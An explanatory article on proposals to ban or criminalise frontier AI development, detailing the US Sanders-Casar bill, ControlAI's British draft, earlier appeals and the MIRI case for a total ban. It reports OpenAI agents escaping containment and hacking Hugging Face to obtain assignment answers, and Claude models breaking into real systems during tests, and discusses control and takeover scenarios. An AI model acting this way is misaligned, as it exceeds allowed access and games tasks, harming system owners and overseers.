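# Banning AI development and making it a crime: the proposals and the arguments for and against

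## What it means to ban AI development, and how the idea reached legislatures

A ban on AI development is a law or treaty that forbids building some class of artificial intelligence. Most AI law so far regulates how companies test, sell or use their systems, but leaves them free to build what they like. Since 2023 campaigners, researchers and some legislators have asked for bans ranging from a six-month halt on the largest projects to a permanent worldwide prohibition. In September 2026 members of the US Congress and of the British Parliament put forward bills that would allow prison sentences for building the most powerful systems, but neither bill is law.

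Nearly all these proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. The term excludes a program that only reads X-rays. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguishes frontier systems, which can serve many purposes, from conventional tools, which perform a specific task.

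### How companies build a frontier model

A law can only forbid acts, so it helps to know which acts go into a frontier model.

AI development needs specialised chips that do vast numbers of simple calculations at once. A few firms design them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones. Because so few companies are involved, governments have a narrow point at which to intervene, by restricting exports or by making suppliers record their customers. The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the second approach. It would require designated suppliers of computing power to keep a register of who uses it, how much and for what.

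Developers install the chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres, which can draw as much electricity as a city. A law can restrict AI development by withholding permission to build these centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates on the dangers of AI.

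The next step is the training run. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what follows. The parameters start out random. The computers give the model text with the next word missing (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one), compare its prediction with the actual word, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of rounds, the model can write, program and answer questions.

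Engineers call the computing power that goes into all this compute, and laws usually measure it by counting training operations, the arithmetic steps in the run (FLOP, in technical writing). A rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations each parameter takes part in when the model makes a prediction and the roughly four when the computers work out the correction. A model with 1 trillion parameters, all in use for every token, that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the run takes about five weeks on 100,000 chips and more than nine years on 1,000. This is why people who want to stop such runs are interested in large clusters of chips, and why existing law contains numerical thresholds.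 The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attached extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The first training run produces a model that predicts text well but is a poor assistant. Developers then refine it, first on worked examples (fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a test scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the parameters to favour high-scoring attempts. Much of the recent gain in ability comes from this later stage, so a law that counted only the first run would miss it. ControlAI's draft is meant to cover both stages. It would have ministers write rules on what training data may contain and what refinement may reward, to limit listed skills such as hacking.

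All of this depends on research staff. They decide what to train and how, and they keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year. A law can address them directly through individual liability, which makes a person legally responsible as well as the employer. Models now do a growing part of the research too. When AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and ControlAI's draft would outlaw work towards it.

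The finished model is a file. Its developer can keep the file on company servers and sell access, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run or modify. A law can forbid publication, but once a model is published, there is no practical way to recall the copies.

### AGI and superintelligence

Several proposals define the AI they would ban by what it can do, regardless of its size. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence far exceeds them at nearly all of it.

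Whether AGI already exists is disputed. OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Three weeks after the release, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described both AGI and superintelligence as theoretical.

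Advocates of a ban also disagree about what "superintelligence" means. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has organised two of the main public appeals, defines it as a system that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. In *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, defines it as one that outperforms humans at *all* of them. The American bill, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which covers AGI. If Brockman was right about Astra, the bill might already apply to a product on the market. ControlAI's draft makes no reference to intelligence and defines superintelligence by whether a system could overpower or evade the British state.

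### Four questions inside one word

Headlines use "ban" for all these proposals. The word covers four separate questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next.

The main proposals target frontier AI, AGI or superintelligence rather than all AI. Some also cover precursors, meaning capabilities, resources or lines of research that could lead to superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wrote the American bill with Sanders, told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported.

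Proposals differ in how long a ban would last. A pause is a temporary halt, either for a fixed time or until rules exist. A conditional prohibition lifts once stated conditions are met, for example when scientists agree that the technology is safe. Other proposals would ban development indefinitely. In practice, a conditional prohibition may differ little from an indefinite one if nobody knows how to meet the condition.

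A ban on AI development could exempt medical research, developers who take approved precautions, or the state's own armed forces. A total ban exempts none of them. It is harder to write than it sounds, because the body that enforces a law is usually the one most tempted to exempt itself. British statutes generally bind the government only if they include a provision to that effect, and ControlAI's draft includes one.

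Unlike an appeal to companies, a statute can impose penalties. It can fine or dissolve a company, and it can also imprison the executive who approved a project or the engineer who ran it.

| Proposal | What it would stop | How long | Exceptions | Who would face punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All other AI work | Nobody |
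| Eliezer Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | New large training runs, worldwide | Indefinitely | None, armies and governments included | No criminal penalties named; states would use force against rogue data centres |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Until science and the public are satisfied | None named | Nobody named |
| Sanders–Casar bill, US, September 2026 | Superintelligence; for a time, advanced AI too | Permanently; the pause ends when federal rules exist | None in the sponsors' summary | Individuals (up to 20 years in prison) and companies |
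| Sobel bill, UK, September 2026 (ControlAI's draft) | Superintelligence and some precursors | No end date | None for good aims or voluntary safety codes; binds the state | Individuals (up to life in prison) and companies |

The American bill contains two measures. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* separately describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI that ends once a federal regulator has written safety rules. A legislator could support one measure and oppose the other.

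### From an open letter to two bills

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. It proposed that the pause be public and verifiable, and that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols. Other AI research could continue. If the companies would not agree quickly, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", a phrase that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted three years later in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

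No leading developer stopped, and no government required them to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, within the six months the letter had asked for. The request was also hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the compute used to train it, so nobody outside the company could say exactly which training runs would count as more powerful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Proposals for a pause and for a total ban thus entered public debate within days of each other.

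For the next two years, promises of restraint came mostly from companies acting voluntarily. Anthropic said in 2023 it would pause scaling its models or delay their release if they outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 they would halt development in similar circumstances. Sanders's office, which collected these promises for its September 2026 announcement, says none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to back them up.

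On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories who seldom appear together, including the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute's 2023 letter had used one company's latest product as its threshold and set a time limit in months, whereas the new statement applied to a level of ability that no system was generally thought to have reached. Miotti explicitly called for a ban in TIME that November, and cited the recovery of the ozone layer as evidence that countries can act together against a common danger.

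Legislators took up the subject over the winter. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government in the House of Lords whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Around the same time, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. Sanders's data-centre bill followed on 25 March and went to a Senate committee.

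In July it emerged that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment during a safety exercise. They had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Sanders cited the episode on 3 September when he and Casar announced their bill. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

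The British bill reached Parliament first. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had announced it in PoliticsHome as a security measure, arguing that a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. He introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government had already declined to back it, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were leaving room for narrower national security measures.

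Sanders and Casar published their proposal on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The day before it was published, President Trump had told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The proposal had not become law by early December. Sobel's bill started from a weak position too. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on AI safety, which still listed a "power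 to stop" among the gaps in British law.

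## What the American and British bills would make a crime

A criminal law has to specify an act, the state of mind of the person who does it, and a penalty. The American bill mainly forbids possessing AI systems with certain abilities, while the British bill mainly forbids the work of giving a system those abilities, with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

### The American bill, as announced and as introduced

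Sanders and Casar issued a one-page summary on 3 September 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5493, on 23 September. The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than the summary did, and adds a list of lesser systems that it would also forbid anyone to have.

A system can count as superintelligence in two ways, one of which is by comparison with people. Sanders and Casar's summary included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The introduced text, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti also uses "exceeds" and doesn't mention matching. A machine exactly as good as people at everything would therefore fall outside this half of the definition, so the bill no longer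 covers AGI as such. The difference may be small in practice, because a computer that reasons as well as a person will usually work faster and remember more, and would soon outperform people in most tasks.

The other half of the bill's definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary had mentioned only disempowerment, which it said included overthrowing or undermining the US government. This half of the definition makes no comparison with human ability, so a system could meet it while being worse than people at most things.

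The introduced bill lists precursors to superintelligence, which the September summary did not, and this is probably the change that matters most for companies. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill treats any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor and names six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. According to Roll Call, the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and a system modifying its own functions. A system with any one of the six would be illegal. The sponsors themselves have attributed hacking and automated research to models that companies already run.

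The summary had been more lenient about some of the same abilities. It proposed an agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks, which implies that a developer could have a model with such a capability and then train it out. Under the introduced text, the developer would already have committed an offence by having the model.

The bill also covers more kinds of involvement than the summary, which would have stopped people from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill says no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait. "Possess" covers someone who obtained the model from somebody else, and "fund" covers investors. Deployment can be external or internal, so a company could not keep its most capable model off the market and use it privately to build the next one.

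In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill. Reason found that the existing bill uses the term only once and does not define it. In practice, the bill would cover recursive self-improvement through the trait about automating research.

### The pause and the charters

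Alongside its permanent bans, the American bill would halt work on "advanced" AI. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The summary of 3 September gave no number. The European Union uses the same figure to impose extra duties on developers, not to stop their work. A large company could easily reach this threshold. With 100,000 chips of the kind described earlier, each achieving 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of that size takes about three days. A modest firm could still do it with 1,000 chips in nine and a half months.

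The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The earlier summary also required clear rules, but the regulator only had to be "up and running". Full staffing is an odd condition for a criminal prohibition because it depends on the president, who nominates officials, and the Senate, which confirms them. A president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would keep the pause in force, even without meaning to.

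Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A charter is government permission to exist as a company or to carry on a particular business; national banks in the United States have them. Roll Call reported that developers would also have to submit plans before they began building a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. For the largest models, this would reverse the ordinary rule that a company may build whatever no law forbids. A charter would probably not help a company whose model had a precursor trait, since the ban on such models applies to every person and has no end date.

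### Twenty years, and the end of the company

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The September summary applied that maximum to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the pauses and prohibitions, so a training run that failed or that inspectors interrupted could still lead to a conviction. Cappelletti reports that the introduced bill applies the 20-year maximum only in some cases.

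Sanders and Casar called the sentence similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the nearest equivalent in federal law is harsher. Since 2004, the Atomic Energy Act has set a minimum of 25 years for anyone who knowingly takes part in making an atomic weapon, or possesses one, without authority. The bill's 20 years is a maximum, and a judge could impose a much shorter sentence.

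The summary proposed "the corporate death penalty" for companies, which normally means that the state revokes a company's charter and dissolves it. For a large AI developer, this would be a harsher penalty than any fine on record, but it would also hurt employees and shareholders who had no part in the offence. The summary also proposed that the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

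The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American criminal law, recklessness ordinarily means that a person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead. Under that definition, a researcher who never imagined that a model could hack would be careless but not guilty, while one who read a test report suggesting that it could and kept training it might be guilty. The relevant risk would be that the model had this ability, so prosecutors would not have to prove that it harmed anyone or that the researcher knew it might.

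### The British draft: a test of power over the state

ControlAI had put its draft online by May 2026, over three months before Sobel presented his bill. An MP needs only a title to introduce a bill under the Ten Minute Rule, and the text often follows shortly before the second reading, so Parliament may debate different wording from that below.

The draft gives its powers to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing and domestic security, and it defines superintelligence in terms of security too. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the authorities that protect the country. The draft names the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A court would have to find both that the system could do such damage and that this ability came from its power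 over the authorities. An AI that was better than every living mathematician would be legal if the police could switch it off, while a much less capable system might be illegal if it could disable the army's communications and avoid being shut down.

The test is based on capability, so a perfectly obedient system would qualify too, and this is deliberate. For the same reason, the draft covers the government's own projects, and even the police could not legally have a system capable of overpowering them.

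It would be unsafe to wait for proof that such a system existed, so most of the draft deals with its precursors. It divides them into resources, skills and accelerants, and sets different rules for each.

*Resources* are measurable inputs, and ministers must list compute as one. Buying or owning compute would not be an offence. Designated suppliers would have to keep their register of users and also send the Home Secretary regular returns, which would include any customer that takes more than a set share of their capacity.

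*Skills* are abilities of an AI system that suggest superintelligence is near. The draft requires ministers to list four:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- obtaining money or credit on a scale that would pay for infrastructure and staff;
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

In each case the system must be able to act independently. It still counts as independent if a person takes part only nominally, or merely supplies resources and carries out the system's directions. Otherwise a developer could have an employee type in the model's output and claim that a human did the work.

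*Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft requires ministers to list one of them, automated AI research, in which AI systems acting with "material autonomy" do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. Its examples of this work include choosing hypotheses, designing training methods and making specialised chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research without a human having specified or approved them before each material stage.

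The precursors in the British draft resemble the traits in the American bill. Both include hacking, weapons design and automated research, and manipulation is close to deception. The American bill makes it a crime to have a system with one of the traits, while the British draft makes it a crime to try to improve the skill or pursue the research. A company that kept a model already good at hacking could therefore be breaking the American law but not the British one, unless the model was powerful enough to count as superintelligence. Even if the company had broken no rule, the Home Secretary could still order it to stop using the model for up to six months at a time.

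Ministers would have to complete the law on all three kinds of precursor by regulation. The draft would take effect three months after royal assent, but it sets no deadline for regulations on compute, the four skills or automated research, so a government could delay them for some time.

### Intent, recklessness and the excuses that do not count

| Offence in ControlAI's draft | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
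|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intent or recklessness | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intent | The same |
| Pursuing an accelerant, such as automated AI research | Intent | The same |
| Ignoring the precautions that ministers prescribe for developers | No reasonable excuse | A fine, at a level ministers set |
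| Concealing or falsifying information that suppliers or developers must give | Intent to conceal | Two years in prison |
| Obstructing an inspector, or disobeying a notice or emergency direction | Intent to obstruct, or no reasonable excuse for disobeying | Two years in prison |

The first row covers more than it seems to. "Facilitating" includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in one of the four skills, which means one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase. For example, a security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks so that the clients can repair the weaknesses. Because the training is designed to make the model better at breaking in without human help, it would count as facilitating superintelligence under the draft's wording. The maximum sentence is life.

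Under the draft, a company charged with intentional development could not defend itself by arguing that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind" (including protecting people), that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a side-product of research for another purpose. The second exclusion matters most for the large developers, because their published safety policies are mostly voluntary commitments, and complying with them would be no defence.

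Recklessness in the draft covers more than it does in American law. A person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that their work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, they went ahead despite the risk or failed to give it due consideration, and a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. A developer who gave the danger too little thought, or none, could therefore be guilty and face a life sentence. English courts once applied a similar rule to criminal damage. The House of Lords abandoned it in 2003, in the case of two boys aged 11 and 12 who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and held that a defendant must have been aware of the risk. The Law Lords were troubled that the old rule judged children by what an adult would have noticed. The draft avoids that injustice because its test takes the defendant's knowledge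 and expertise into account.

It also makes recklessness easier to prove. If a developer's work led to a material improvement in a listed skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk. If the developer also ignored a precaution that ministers prescribe for training, and the lapse was connected with the risk, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Extra precautions count in the developer's favour, but the court must disregard any that were meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence instead of preventing its development. A judge deciding whether a laboratory had been reckless would have to ignore its work on containment, or on training its models to be obedient, even if it had spent half its budget on this. This rule is the draft's clearest expression of the view behind it, that nobody should build a superintelligence, whatever precautions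 they take.

### Who answers for the offence

The fine for companies follows the formula of Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. For a developer with a turnover of £36.5 billion a year, the maximum would be £3.65 billion. If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5 per cent of the developer's average daily turnover, which in this case is £5 million, for each further day.

The court must also confiscate whatever a convicted offender used or produced in the project, and then order it destroyed unless investigators need it as evidence. This includes the model's parameters, partly trained versions, data, code, chips, research records and every copy. The research records are a notable inclusion because the owner of a destroyed model could pay to train it again, but the records may hold the only account of how to do it.

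When sentencing an individual, a judge must consider the person's role and level of control, any senior position, any steps taken to reduce the risk of developing superintelligence, and any cooperation with the authorities. A junior programmer would presumably receive a much lighter sentence than the chief executive. The draft sets no minimum sentence for either.

Section 22 determines which individuals can be prosecuted. Anyone who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is also guilty of it. As written, this could include a technician who installs the chips and a contractor who rates a model's answers.

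Such people have a defence, but the accused must show all three parts of it: that he did not intend to take part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence, that he could not reasonably have known he was doing so, and that he took all reasonable steps to make sure he was not. A technician who had no idea what the chips were for, but never asked, might satisfy the first two and fail the third. An employee who made every inquiry would still fail the second if a court later thought he should have guessed. British courts have sometimes softened such clauses in other statutes, so that the accused only has to raise some evidence and the prosecution must then disprove the defence. Parliament could do the same here by changing a few words.

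Under the British bill, the Home Secretary would have six months from royal assent to set up confidential channels for whistle-blowers and grant immunity to those who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Separate rules would protect people who report their own accidents, if they had taken prescribed measures to avoid them. People who report someone else's offence before coming under investigation could have their own liability reduced.

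The draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. It covers people who direct that work from abroad, but a British researcher who moves to Zurich and works only there commits no offence.

The drafting also shows signs of haste. The section on fines for ignoring the prescribed precautions cites the wrong subsection, which covers when the Home Secretary must review an assessment. A committee would quickly correct the error, but a defendant's lawyer would exploit it if it remained.

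### One engineer under both laws

Suppose an engineer in London works on an AI agent that her employer uses to make its next model cheaper to train. The agent designs experiments, writes the code, runs them on a rented cluster and uses the results to choose what to try next. Nobody approves the individual experiments. The engineer rewrites the part that chooses experiments so that the agent wastes fewer runs. She has no wish to build a superintelligence and thinks of the job as saving electricity.

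Under ControlAI's draft, her agent has material autonomy because it does a substantial part of the research and influences the methods, and no person approves each material stage in advance. She works on it intentionally, and the offence does not require that she wants a superintelligence or has ever thought about one. The same work also counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, so prosecutors could choose between two charges that both carry a life sentence. The three-part defence fails at its first step because she meant to do what she did.

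She might avoid liability if someone approved the agent's plans before each material stage, because the agent would then no longer have material autonomy and the accelerant offence would not apply. The draft does not define a material stage, which might be a day's batch of experiments or a month's programme, or specify what sort of approval is enough. The rule that disregards nominal human involvement appears only in the section on skills, not in the section on automated research. A manager who clicked "approve" on two hundred plans without reading them could therefore argue that he had complied. A judge might well answer that approval requires some thought, but courts usually resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

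Even with approvals, the engineer would have to watch for side effects. Programs that are better at writing and running code tend to be better at breaking into computers. If tests showed a meaningful increase in that skill, a court would presume a substantial risk, and she would have to explain what consideration she had given that risk.

If she worked in San Francisco, her case under the American bill would depend on whether the agent has the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. She might dispute "greatly" if her change saved only a few per cent. But as Reason points out, "automate" has no such qualifier, and most people would call running experiments from start to finish without a person automation. Requiring approvals would not obviously help her, because a system that can do research alone has the capacity even if her employer makes it wait for a signature. She is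 developing it, her employer possesses it, and they are deploying it internally. If she knows what the agent can do, recklessness would not be hard to prove. The maximum sentence would be 20 years, compared with life in London, but in London she could have stayed within the law by adding a signature to the process.

If one of the experiments used 10²⁵ operations or more, she would also breach the pause. Most experiments of this kind use far fewer.

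Her director set the agent its goal and decided that nobody needed to check its experiments. In London he is at least partly responsible for her offence, so section 22 makes him guilty of it too, and his seniority counts at sentencing. If he had instead ordered step-by-step approval and she had secretly switched it off, he would have a defence, but only if he could show that he had taken all reasonable steps, perhaps by having someone inspect the logs. In San Francisco he would risk prosecution for developing and deploying the system, and his liability would again depend on how much he knew.

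The two bills differ most in how they treat investors. The American bill prohibits funding the agent, so anyone who pays for it knowingly or recklessly commits the offence directly. A fund manager who put money into a frontier laboratory would find it hard to plead ignorance after the bill's sponsors had announced publicly that such companies' models automate research. ControlAI's draft British bill has no offence of funding. Under that draft, an investor who sits on the board and votes for the agent's budget is probably partly responsible for what follows, while one who bought shares through a pension plan almost certainly is not, but its wording sets no clear line between them. The draft does treat funding decisions as evidence that somebody directed British activities from abroad. This helps to show that the law applies to a foreign investor, but does not settle whether he is guilty.

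Under the British bill, any cloud supplier, designated or not, would have to tell the Home Secretary if it knew or suspected that someone was using its compute for an offence. A supplier that failed to report would face a civil penalty, and lying about it could bring two years in prison. Offences would be hard to spot because suppliers mostly see how much compute a customer uses. A supplier may know that a customer used 5,000 chips for a week but have no idea who, or what, was choosing the experiments. The Home Secretary would have to publish guidance on what should arouse suspicion.

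Money laundering laws have imposed a similar duty on banks for decades, but they also let a bank that reports a suspicious payment ask the authorities for consent to process it. With that consent, the bank is safe from prosecution. The draft has no such step, so a supplier that reported its customer and kept serving it could still be charged with recklessly facilitating the offence, and would have to rely on the reduced liability for informers. A cautious supplier would cut the customer off at the first suspicion, which may be what the drafters want.

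In America the relevant word is "possess". The agent's parameters are stored on the supplier's disks, much as a tenant's belongings are kept in a landlord's building. American courts usually find that a person possessed something only if the person knew of it and could control it. A supplier that only stored an encrypted file would have a good argument that it did not possess the model, but the argument would be much weaker if the supplier also ran the model for the customer and had read its specifications.

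### Earlier proposals to imprison people

The idea of prison for AI developers is older than either bill. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, published *Defense in Depth*, a report that the State Department had commissioned but did not endorse. It recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models with more compute than a limit set by a new federal agency, and require developers to get permission to train somewhat smaller ones. It also recommended that the government urgently consider banning publication of powerful models' parameters, with jail as a possible penalty. The American bill, two and a half years later, repeats the combination of a compute limit, a new agency and advance permission, but not the emphasis on publication. Gladstone worried that anyone could misuse a published model or strip out its safeguards, while Sanders and Casar would forbid a precursor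 system even if its developer never released it.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025. Starting 180 days after it became law, the bill would ban the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China and the export of American AI technology to China. Anyone who wilfully broke either ban, tried to, or helped someone else to would face the criminal penalties of the existing export-control statute, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The bill would also add a chapter on research that benefits China to the federal criminal code. It was sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

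Hawley's bill sets the same maximum as Sanders and Casar's, but the offences have almost nothing else in common. His applies regardless of how dangerous a system is. It defines artificial intelligence to include any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover a spreadsheet. The technology it covers includes anything that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities, down to circuit boards and hard drives. The required state of mind limits the bill. A person must act "wilfully", which in American criminal law generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, so recklessness would not be enough for a conviction.

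Hawley's bill would allow the engineer in San Francisco to keep improving her agent. But if she built it on an open-weight model, even a weak one, that she had downloaded from a laboratory in Beijing in knowing violation of the ban, she could get 20 years in prison.

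## The case that only a total prohibition can prevent catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known argument for a total ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It expands on the warning Yudkowsky gave in TIME in 2023, and holds that everyone would die no matter who built a superintelligence or why. The protest group Stop AI and the campaigners at ControlAI accept most of the reasoning, though they want different laws. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

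1. Nobody can reliably control an AI that is far smarter than people.
2. The first failure of control may be final, because nobody would be left in a position to try again.
3. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before such a failure becomes possible.
4. A halt in one company or one country only moves the work somewhere else.
5. Therefore the ban must come early, apply worldwide and allow no exceptions.

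The case for a total ban depends on more than the fear of a final failure. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a careful company could not prevent catastrophe by proceeding slowly and stopping short of the danger, because nobody can tell where the danger starts and the company's rivals would carry on without it.

Supporters of a total ban disagree about whether it should be permanent. MIRI's *The Problem* calls for a halt until developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend, which could take several generations of researchers. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, arguing that no experiment could prove a system will stay safe forever.

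### Whether anyone could control it

Engineers train a model rather than writing its goals into it, and MIRI argues that training shapes the model's behaviour without settling what it is aiming at. MIRI's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which used to go with good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. A model trained to be helpful could likewise end up pursuing something that only went along with helpfulness during training.

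A wrong goal does little harm in a chatbot but matters more in a system that can plan over months, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and harder to reach if the system is switched off. MIRI compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces without malice because captures help it win. MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do almost two centuries of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would slow them down. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

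Some supporters of a ban are less certain. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) says that extinction may be more likely than not, and that people could lose control gradually, without a sudden revolt by a rogue system.

Events in 2026 gave the first premise some support. Alex Sobel, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, called the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents an early warning shot. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic (2026) concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted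 signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

These cases show that developers cannot yet rely on a capable agent to stay within the limits they intended. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because human error made the Anthropic cases possible, the models were taking tasks that people had set them too far, and the companies could investigate afterwards. MIRI would expect that at this level of ability, but it fears failures that nobody could investigate.

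The comparison with evolution is open to doubt. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that nobody supervised natural selection, whereas engineers can pause training, test the model and change the process. Companies also have to make products that are useful and lawful. Kraus's main hope is that AI could help solve the control problem, since a model might be capable enough to produce useful research and still behave well enough not to kill anyone.

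Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The second point is stronger. A computer can check a mathematical proof regardless of who wrote it, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a future system will remain obedient. People can still check many smaller results, such as whether a new tool finds a fault that researchers deliberately planted in a model.

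Kraus also questions whether a hostile superintelligence would win. Cheap models could check everything a stronger model writes for signs of malice, and by then there might be billions of other capable agents with an interest in stopping any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents nobody can steer might cooperate with each other and leave people out. This answer assumes that control has already failed for all the agents, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks partial control is achievable and might be enough.

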